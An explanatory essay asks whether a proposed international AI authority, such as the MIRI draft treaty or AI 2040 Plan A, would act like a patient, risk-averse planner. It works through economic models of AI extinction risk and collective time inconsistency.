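# Would an international AI authority behave like a patient, risk-averse planner?

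## What is an international AI authority, and why is it expected to be cautious?

An international AI authority is a body that several states create and empower to permit, limit or halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such body exists. Researchers and campaigners have drafted designs for one because they fear that competing companies and countries will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. The designs differ in how much power states would hand over, but most reflect the expectation that an authority in charge of how fast AI capability may grow will be cautious.

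In economics, a planner is an imagined single decision-maker who chooses for a whole society so as to maximise its welfare. Economists use growth models of AI risk to work out what a planner would do, and the answer depends largely on how patient and risk-averse the planner is. Patience means giving future welfare nearly the same weight as present welfare, which economists express as a low discount rate. At 1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 37% of welfare today, and at 5% it counts for less than 1%. Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average, such as $50 in hand over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. In the models, a higher value of the parameter γ (gamma) means greater risk aversion.

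The planner assumption is the claim that a real authority would choose the same path as a patient, risk-averse planner. Few proponents put it in those words, so readers mostly have to infer it from the proposed designs.

### Powers to inspect, license, limit and build

An authority that could only inspect would check what states declare about their AI chips and data centres, and governments would decide how to respond to its findings. Licensing goes further, because developers would need the authority's permission before training a powerful system. Under a general limit, usually on the amount of computation used in training, the pace of development would depend on how high the limit was set. In the most far-reaching arrangement, states would build advanced AI together in a joint project.

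*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists licensing, joint projects and a halt among the competing proposals for addressing the same danger, and argues for the halt.

A body that builds AI would have to regulate itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contains rules for a body building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at human level across all mental tasks. These rules would be unnecessary if the project could be trusted to stop on its own. Development must stop at fixed risk thresholds. Before each new stage, staff must present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the step is safe. A board of technical experts has binding authority, and both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause.

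### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their draft treaty in November 2025. Its main limits are on the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Developers had already passed the upper limit when the draft appeared. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The starting pace is therefore close to zero, so the important question is who may raise it.

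The Executive Council begins with two members, the US and China, and decides by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, can recall them at any time, and funds the regular budget from its members' contributions. Each Council member can veto any Technical Body decision. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds the rules for amendment and exit.

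| Decision | Who must agree | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing | No run |
| Change a limit in the ordinary way | Technical Body proposes, neither Council member vetoes | The limit stays |
| Keep an emergency change beyond thirty days | Both Council members | The old limit returns |
| Allow a larger run for a purpose such as medicine | Director-General approves, neither Council member vetoes | No run |
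| Amend the agreement | All Council members | The text stays |
| Leave the agreement | The leaving state alone, with 12 months' notice | Not applicable |

The right-hand column lists the default rules, which apply when members cannot agree. The default for a single training run is cautious, because either of the two governments can veto the run. For the limits, the default is to keep whatever is already in force. If the Director-General tightens a threshold in an emergency and one of the two governments disagrees, the looser threshold returns after thirty days. Read literally, the veto even covers an order from the Technical Body to pause a run that shows worrying abilities.

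A fixed limit on computation also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in about two years what now takes 10²⁵. They propose banning research into such algorithms, so the caution of a deadlocked Council depends on how effective that ban is.

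As for the test, Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Conditions for ending it "may include" four things:

- a field of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it;
- an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
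- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

They leave the details open. MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles includes none of these conditions and describes changing a limit as a procedural matter. In practice, the test would be whatever the US and Chinese governments both accept.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, published a looser design called *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a year-by-year story in which the US and China strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The nonprofit offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

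*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* tells a story in which the two governments declare their computing capacity, halt new training runs while they negotiate, and then let companies resume with their research open to all. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Companies train stronger systems under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of top human experts and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in guarded data centres. Around 2040 governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

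Even at this "slow" pace, world output roughly doubles every year for part of the 2030s. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a cap that limits growth in robot and computer production to fourfold a year, and predicts that this cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

The scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo's team has no world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verify, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. A "Consortium" of governments settles what remains. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who "bargain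 and threaten," and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. In general, a training practice is banned everywhere once "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" agree that it is unsafe. Practices are therefore legal by default, which is the reverse of the MIRI rule for training runs.

Alexander writes that the handover comes only once people are "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned, and according to the interview with Kokotajlo, the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. These conditions sound strict, but neither account identifies who would decide whether they have been met.

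The main objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that the plan gives a great deal of detail on how rivals would watch each other and how each could destroy the other's new data centres, but almost none on how they would settle a disagreement by less drastic means. The essay's author sees little reason to expect wise decisions from a contest of bargaining strength, and cannot tell whether the Consortium's good judgement in the story is a forecast or a hope. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that even the loose version improves on the status quo, and that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. This reasonably defends the plan as an improvement, but it doesn't support the forecast of wise decisions. Alexander also explains that the scenario simply assumes America, one of the two main parties, "makes only good choices",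 while every other country behaves as it naturally would.

According to Alexander, the plan does not go slower mainly because a longer delay gives the deal more time to collapse. The START and New START arms treaties lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years. The team also assumes that a cheating state could hide about 1.5% of its chips and would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them. During a longer delay, better hardware would make dangerous training possible on small machines, and other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would keep accumulating. The plan's pace therefore depends heavily on how long the agreement is expected to last, and a planner who could bind everyone for a century might choose to go slower.

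### Why proponents expect caution

One reason to expect caution, stated openly and often, is that an authority would have no rival to race. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, when no single lab could slow down alone without falling behind. PauseAI, a campaign group, makes the same point about countries. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says joint regulation is attractive because it would let the US and China both "take the time they need" without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

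This argument is sound, but it removes only one motive for haste. In the 2031 episode, the reason for letting AI systems learn on the job is the "huge economic value" of doing so, and that temptation would exist even in a world with a single government.

Proponents also rely implicitly on the fact that an authority has no shareholders. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's prediction that the leading AI companies will "rationalize arguments for why the deal is bad" because they stand to gain so much power without it. The implied contrast is with governments. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that disliking the companies' incentives doesn't guarantee that an intergovernmental body's incentives would be better. Companies also keep training and selling AI under Plan A, so their shareholders would still have an interest in every decision the authority makes.

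The third reason to expect caution is that the authority would have a duty to everyone, though here too the link to caution is only implied. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* objects that a few people in a handful of companies now make choices that could affect the whole world, including whether to build superintelligence, and calls for international cooperation to make such decisions legitimate. But a legitimate authority need not be cautious, because if it answered to all of humanity, it would hear from many people who want cures and higher incomes soon.

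The MIRI draft also gives worried governments a veto, but Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement mainly as a way to assure each power about the other and to keep decisions quick. They do not argue that it will make the Council careful. Under Plan A, a worried government has no veto, but it can threaten to bring about the destruction of its rival's new computing capacity and lose its own in return. That threat is poorly suited to a dispute about one training method.

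These reasons rest on an inference from the size of the danger to how governments will behave. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt, and they believe that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will. A risk-averse planner would readily agree to halt, but the claim that real governments would do so is a political forecast, and not everyone at MIRI is confident in it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who thinks that an honest reading of alignment research under Plan A would probably be that we should back off, and that "humans are unlikely to listen rather than push through". Soares therefore prefers a full stop, so his argument for caution rests on doubt that governments would act like a risk-averse planner.

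### Five claims inside the assumption

Social scientists have named several ways a careful organisation can stop being careful. Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from its founding purpose, as when a chess club gradually becomes a bar. Capture happens when the parties a regulator oversees, or a few of its members or funders, steer it for their own benefit. A small example is a food inspector who writes gentle reports about a restaurant chain in the hope of a job there. Time inconsistency means making a plan that one will later want to abandon even though nothing unexpected has happened, as when people set an alarm for six and switch it off when it rings. A government might sincerely promise in 2030 to wait for proof of alignment, then decide in 2036, after several years of enormous growth and no bad news, that one more step looks harmless.

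An authority could fail in one of these ways but not the others, so it helps to split the planner assumption into claims that can be tested separately.

1. The authority acts as one decision-maker. If its decisions change when the membership or the balance of power changes, while the evidence about risk stays the same, this claim is in trouble. So is it if the members repeatedly end up with an outcome that none of them wanted.

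2. It gives the far future weight. Against this would count a record of trading large long-run benefits for small immediate ones, or of decisions that follow election dates and budget years.

3. It avoids gambles with very large losses. The telling observation is a body that permits an activity after its own experts have warned of a small chance of disaster, for the sake of a moderate gain. A body that tightens its rules only after an accident also fails here, even if the new rules are strict.

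4. It serves the public, and not itself or its clients. One would look for decisions that depart from scientific advice in the direction that industry or the largest funders prefer, and for tasks that bring in money and staff but do little for the original purpose.

5. It can hold the pace it chooses. Members that exceed the limits, hide activity or leave without serious consequences would refute this. So would an authority that announces a slow path and later loosens it although it has learned nothing new.

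The fifth claim depends heavily on what each member state could get by leaving or ignoring the authority (its outside option). It also affects the other claims. Plan A, for example, chooses a faster path because it doubts that a deal would last.

A slow pace alone would not confirm any of the five, since two governments that cannot agree on anything may also move slowly. The response to new evidence distinguishes caution from deadlock. A planner tightens restrictions after bad news and relaxes them after good news, while a deadlocked council leaves them unchanged in both cases.

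No international AI authority exists, so all the evidence on these claims comes from analogies with bodies that govern other things, such as nuclear material, money, disease or fish. Scher and colleagues attach historical precedents to the articles of their draft, but acknowledge that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work for AI.

The analogies can mislead in either direction. Kokotajlo notes that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to the state that owns them than advanced AI would be, since a stockpile is very unlikely to turn on its owner. Governments that believed this would have a stronger selfish reason to be careful than the nuclear powers ever had. But few regulated activities have offered anything like the economic growth that those who press ahead would gain in the same scenario.

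## Would a patient, risk-averse planner slow AI down?

In economic models of AI risk, the planner often doesn't choose a slow, steady pace. In some models, the planner runs AI at full speed for a few years and then stops for good. In others, the planner welcomes faster invention but restricts how people use it. Neither patience nor risk aversion always pushes the planner in the expected direction.

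### How long to run a dangerous machine

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built the simplest of these models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). While AI runs, it makes consumption per person grow at a fast rate g, but it also carries a hazard rate δ (delta), the chance per year that it kills everyone, given that it has not done so already. The planner chooses only how many years, T, to run the AI. Over that time, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Survivors keep that final level of consumption for ever.

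To weigh growth against danger, the planner needs a price for life. Let u(c) be how good a year of life is at consumption c, with death counted as zero, and let u′(c) be what one more unit of consumption adds. The ratio u(c)/(u′(c)c) is then the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner runs the AI until

u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ.

The left side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another purchase. The right side is the growth the planner gets per unit of risk.

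In the American data Jones uses, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio starts at roughly 6. With growth of 10% and a hazard rate of 1% a year, the right side is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough for the ratio to reach 10, and how long that takes depends on γ.

Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For the ratio to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so this planner accepts about a 33% chance of extinction.

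With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the formula for a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however much people consume. The ratio becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than now. The planner stops after about 4.5 years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a risk of about 2%.

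All of these planners would refuse to start if the hazard rate were 2%, because the right side would then be 5, already below 6. Jones says that both hazard rates are made up and that our uncertainty surely includes both. So the logarithmic planner goes from forty years of AI to none when the hazard rate, which nobody can estimate precisely, doubles from 1% to 2%.

In this model, a patient planner stops at the same point as an impatient one, because the stopping rule does not include the discount rate. Growth and danger both arrive at once, and welfare is constant afterward, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

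The planner in the model also has no reason to go slowly. If AI progress were twice as fast and twice as dangerous per year, the ratio g/δ would still be 10, and the planner with γ = 2 would reach the same stopping point in half the time, at the same total risk of 4%. A cautious planner stops early instead of slowing down. But the model omits the main reason for going slowly: safety research might lower δ in the meantime. Jones acknowledges that delay could then be the better choice.

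### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble. If the planner adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with some probability, and otherwise growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. With γ = 2, the planner adopts AI only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even a "singularity" that made consumption infinite overnight would raise that limit to only 7.1%, because welfare cannot exceed 7 and ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of the way there anyway.

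The limits change a great deal if AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The ceiling on welfare limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. A lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. When AI's benefit is medical, raising risk aversion from γ = 2 to γ = 3 barely changes the planner's choice.

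If AI extends lives, patience can make a planner accept more risk. In the singularity case with γ = 2 and no medical benefit from AI, lowering the discount rate (net of births) from 1% to slightly below zero reduces the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, as expected of a planner with a long future to protect. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from about 30% to 91%, because the patient planner also counts the longer lives of every later generation. Jones gives a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year. Doubling the lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who sums everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

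I would not put much weight on the 91%, because the comparison is with a world where the death rate never falls without AI.

If ordinary medicine would reach the same point fifty years later, the gamble gains only a fifty-year head start. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people instinctively think extinction is worse. Counting it as worse would lower all these limits.

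### How little risk would a benevolent planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result from a similar setup. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something close to it.) Their planner can raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year by letting AI take over economic decisions, at some risk of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 45% with risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility) and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

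They also consider dangers that arrive later. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would go ahead only if it were at least 196 years away. If the hazard rate kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, this planner would almost never go ahead.

The limit is much lower than in Jones's model, in large part because Growiec and Prettner place a higher value on being alive. They measure consumption against a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than death, and their results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using 6 in their calculation and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The near-zero limit therefore depends on a very high value of life as much as on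 risk aversion, and American data on what people pay for safety point to the lower value.

Growiec and Prettner's results on patience are also more mixed than their claim that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. The claim holds with logarithmic utility, where cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. With risk aversion of 1.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, because welfare then has a ceiling and a longer future mainly adds to what extinction would destroy.

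A planner can also spend money to reduce the danger. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. A planner this worried might still want advanced AI if it were made safe first.

### Why standing still can be dangerous

So far, we have assumed that the alternative to AI carries no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. The cumulative risk, X, is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, and the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

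If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Freezing technology at any level with a positive hazard rate lets the cumulative hazard grow without limit, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably go wrong.

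Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and humanity will pass through the same levels whatever happens, then moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level. This halves the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over time, and so lowers the total risk. Speed makes no difference if the hazard rate never falls far enough for long-run survival to be possible.

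The hazard rate should eventually fall because richer societies buy more safety. In the model, the planner can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, consumption is too valuable to give up and the future is worth less, so the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds little and there is more to protect, so the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this hump-shaped path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution.

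Whether this is enough depends on the planner's risk aversion, γ. If γ is above 1, the planner reduces the hazard rate fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or lower, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1% today, the hazard rate starts to fall about 25 years from now and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Advocates of a slowdown would predict the opposite, but the effect is small.

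Patience makes this planner spend more on safety but doesn't slow the growth of technology, because the model takes that growth rate as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, since faster growth helps partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth can give a planner both more consumption and more safety.

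According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early version of the model made consumption the source of the danger, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. The 2024 model lets technology raise the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this meets his objection. They still have to assume that a society could push the hazard rate down if it held its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on protection. Otherwise, society would not survive at any rate of growth. It is an open question whether such spending could reduce the risk from superintelligence enough to satisfy this assumption.

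### When speed adds risk

The case for speed weakens if the danger comes from change itself. The essay *a simple model of agi deployment risk* separates state risks, which come from staying in a vulnerable state, from transition risks, which come from leaving it. Living with large nuclear arsenals is a state risk, while switching on the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). With ζ = 1, as in Jones's simple model, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total risk doubles. Without any safety response, acceleration raises risk whenever ζ is above 1. ζ could be above 1 if, for example, five new systems launched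 together interact in dangerous ways that people would have noticed had the systems launched one at a time.

A planner can tolerate more speed if it responds by tightening safety. Once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to restraint. With β = 2, the limit is 5 if γ is 1.5 but only 2 if γ is 3, so acceleration becomes harmful at a lower ζ for a more risk-averse planner. This result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

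If all the danger came from transitions, stopping completely would be safest, because the later steps would never happen. A slow path that still passes through every step lacks this advantage, and if ζ is below 1, it is more dangerous than a fast path.

Acceleration can also increase risk when safeguards improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate equals the level of technology multiplied by a safeguard factor of 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Alignment research would resemble this example if it took a fixed number of years however fast AI improved. The example would not apply if researchers learned mostly by studying more capable systems,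 because slowing AI would then slow safety research too.

The remaining way speed could add risk is through bad policy. The optimistic results assume that someone eventually balances consumption against safety correctly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting failure to do so could overturn those results. Their case for acceleration therefore also depends on the planner assumption. Anyone who doubts that a real authority would spend enough on safety in time has less reason to welcome fast growth, as well as less reason to trust the authority's judgement about slowing it.

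### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist, ignoring future generations. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

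Waiting can make sense if safety research lowers the risk, but people have a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year they wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what is left each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is four years. If it removes only 1%, launching immediately is best. In most of the cases Bostrom examines, the best delay is under ten years, but it is much longer when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

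Patience can again favour either an earlier or a later launch. If superintelligence only lengthens life, a planner who discounts the future waits longer than a patient one, because the extra centuries count for less and the danger is immediate. If life afterwards would also be far better, the effect can reverse, because an impatient planner wants the better life soon. Risk aversion about length of life consistently but moderately favours waiting.

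In many cases Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, safety researchers could study the real system. Plan A is broadly similar in that it stops for a long time at the level of top human experts, but it takes much longer to get there. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

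The most serious objection is that the answer depends mostly on whom the planner counts. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would replace the personal death rate of 2.5% a year in the example above with the 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction used by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. That planner would wait about 38 years and launch at a risk of about 1%. Even if people now alive would give up only a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, the best wait before launch would grow from nine years to nearly twenty, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

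Critics add that existing people care about more than their own years. Many want their children to live and humanity to continue. The calculation also gives little weight to other routes to longer life, such as research on ageing, and leaves out futures worse than death. It doesn't account for how the years are shared out. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42.

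Bostrom has replied that the 97% describes life expectancy and is not a level of risk anyone should find acceptable, and that later versions of the model allow for diminishing returns to longer life. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, which reasonably describes most public budgets. An authority that served its present citizens and was careful with their lives might therefore launch decades before a planner who counted future people as well.

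### Which assumptions push which way

In the table, "slower" covers a later launch, an earlier stop and a refusal to start.

| Assumption | Effect on the planner's choice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More risk aversion, AI raises only incomes | Slower | Jones; Growiec and Prettner |
| More risk aversion, AI also halves the death rate | Slightly slower | Jones |
| More risk aversion, only present people count | Slower | Bostrom |
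| More patience, growth and danger arrive together | No effect | Jones, simple model |
| More patience, one-off risk, AI raises only incomes, γ clearly above 1 | Slower | Jones; Growiec and Prettner |
| More patience, one-off risk, AI raises only incomes, logarithmic utility | Faster | Growiec and Prettner |
| More patience, AI also halves the death rate | Faster | Jones |
| More patience, only present people count | Faster if AI mainly lengthens life, slower if it makes life far better | Bostrom |
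| More patience or risk aversion, existing technology is already dangerous | More spending on safety, with the growth of technology taken as given | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Existing technology is dangerous and later technology safer | Faster | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Danger rises more than in proportion to speed, with no safety response | Slower | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Safeguards need a fixed amount of time | Slower | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |

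Risk aversion lowers the risk a planner will accept in every model where its effect has been studied, but patience can favor either a faster or a slower pace. Evidence that an authority takes a long view would therefore not be enough to predict the pace it would choose.

Caution and slowness therefore need to be measured separately. Caution depends on how much danger an authority accepts for a given benefit and what it gives up for safety, while slowness depends on how fast capability grows. An authority that raced to human-level AI and then kept it in guarded data centres until the evidence was good would not be slow, but it might be cautious. A deadlocked council that kept an outdated computation limit for thirty years would be slow without necessarily being cautious.

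## Can many governments act as one patient decision-maker?

A single planner has one discount rate, but each member of an international AI authority would have its own. A group that takes all its members' rates into account tends to make patient plans for the distant future and then act impatiently when that future arrives. A treaty can hold the members to their original plan only as long as each of them would rather stay than leave.

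### Two states with different discount rates

Suppose two governments with equal weight decide together how fast AI may advance. One discounts future welfare at 1% a year and the other at 7%, and neither ever changes its mind. To value welfare t years from now, the group averages the two discount factors, so one unit counts for

½(e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.07t)).

The group's discount rate for year t is the percentage rate at which this number is falling at that point.

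| Years from now | Group's discount rate | Impatient state's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 35% |
| 25 | 2.1% | 18% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The group's rate falls because the impatient state hardly cares about year 50, so its view has little effect on plans for that year. But once year 50 is the present, the impatient state cares about it as much as its partner does. If the two still have equal weight, the group's rate returns to 4%.

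This can lead the group to reverse a decision. An AI system might bring 25% more welfare if the group launched it ten years later, after more safety work. At today's rates, the group waits ten years only for a gain of at least 43%, so it wouldn't delay a launch now. For a launch due in year 50, it would accept a gain of 13%, so it plans to delay that launch. When year 50 arrives, the group again requires 43%, so it launches without waiting. It has learned nothing new, and neither the patient state, which always favored waiting, nor the impatient state, which always opposed it, has changed its preference.

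Jackson and Yariv (2015) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is general. They assume that each member has a constant discount rate, that welfare adds up over time, and that all members live with the results of the same decisions. They also require that the group never reject an option that every member prefers. If the members' discount rates differ, any group that meets this requirement and gives weight to more than one member must be time-inconsistent. When the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' welfare, the inconsistency is a bias towards the present.

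The group could avoid this by fixing its rate at 4% for ever, but it would then sometimes reject policies that every member wants. Suppose a policy adds 15 units of welfare now, removes 85 in year 25 and adds 100 in year 50. The government that discounts at 7% values it at about +3, mainly because of the early gain, and the government that discounts at 1% values it at about +9, mainly because of the late gain. At 4% the policy is worth about −3, so the group would reject it even though both governments support it.

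Majority voting can rank long-term plans inconsistently. Unless a majority shares the same discount rate, there are plans A, B and C such that one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and yet another prefers A to C. The result then depends on who sets the agenda.

### The laboratory test

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who decide for others also show present bias. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The computer then paid another participant according to one of the three roles in the group.

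In an earlier version of their theory paper, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe an experiment in which nobody had to wait for money. Tokens of different colours stood for different periods, and each group member exchanged later tokens for money at a lower rate. One choice was between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second. A second-period token was worth 20% as much as a first-period token to one group member and 90% as much to another, so the early option paid these two members 105 each and the late one paid them 32 and 144. Participants then faced the same choice moved one period later, which reduced the payments to 21 and 95 for the earlier option and 6 and 130 for the later one. More than a third of participants took the earlier tokens in the first case and the later tokens in the second.

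Across three such pairs of choices, 75% of participants were biased towards the present and only one person was consistent. If everyone had chosen at random, the chance of so many people being present-biased would have been about 1 in 10²⁸. Roughly a third of participants chose as if they were only adding up the payments, while the rest also disliked inequality.

The experiment shows that ordinary people produce the inconsistency on their own when they try to be fair to patient and impatient members. It is weaker evidence about governments, which bargain for their own interests and can record their earlier agreements.

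### Averaging, voting and binding

A falling discount rate doesn't have to cause reversals. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) uses the opinions of 2,160 economists to show that even if each of them believes in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions makes the effective social rate fall over time. A group that sets 4% for 2030 and 1.3% for 2080 stays consistent if it keeps to those dates, but reversals can arise if its successors restart the schedule at 4%. Weitzman also treats the opinions as uncertain estimates of one correct rate. That assumption fits poorly when two governments care about the future to different degrees, because no later evidence will show that one was wrong.

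Another solution is to let the members' weights change over time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) shows that a group whose members have different discount rates can stay consistent if the weights follow a particular rule. In the example, the patient state would need about 95% of the weight by year 50. The impatient state implicitly accepts this when it signs the plan, but its government in year 50 would probably object to having almost no influence.

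In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) model a series of committees that can't bind their successors. Each period, a new committee decides how much of a shared resource to use, such as a fishery or a national investment fund, knowing that later committees will decide afresh. With logarithmic utility, their formula implies that our two states use 1.75% of the resource this year. The states' ideal plan would cut this to about 1.04% by year 50, but the committee of year 50 uses 1.75% again. The committees are still much more patient than the states' average discount rate of 4% would suggest, since a single planner with a discount rate of 1.75% would use the same share.

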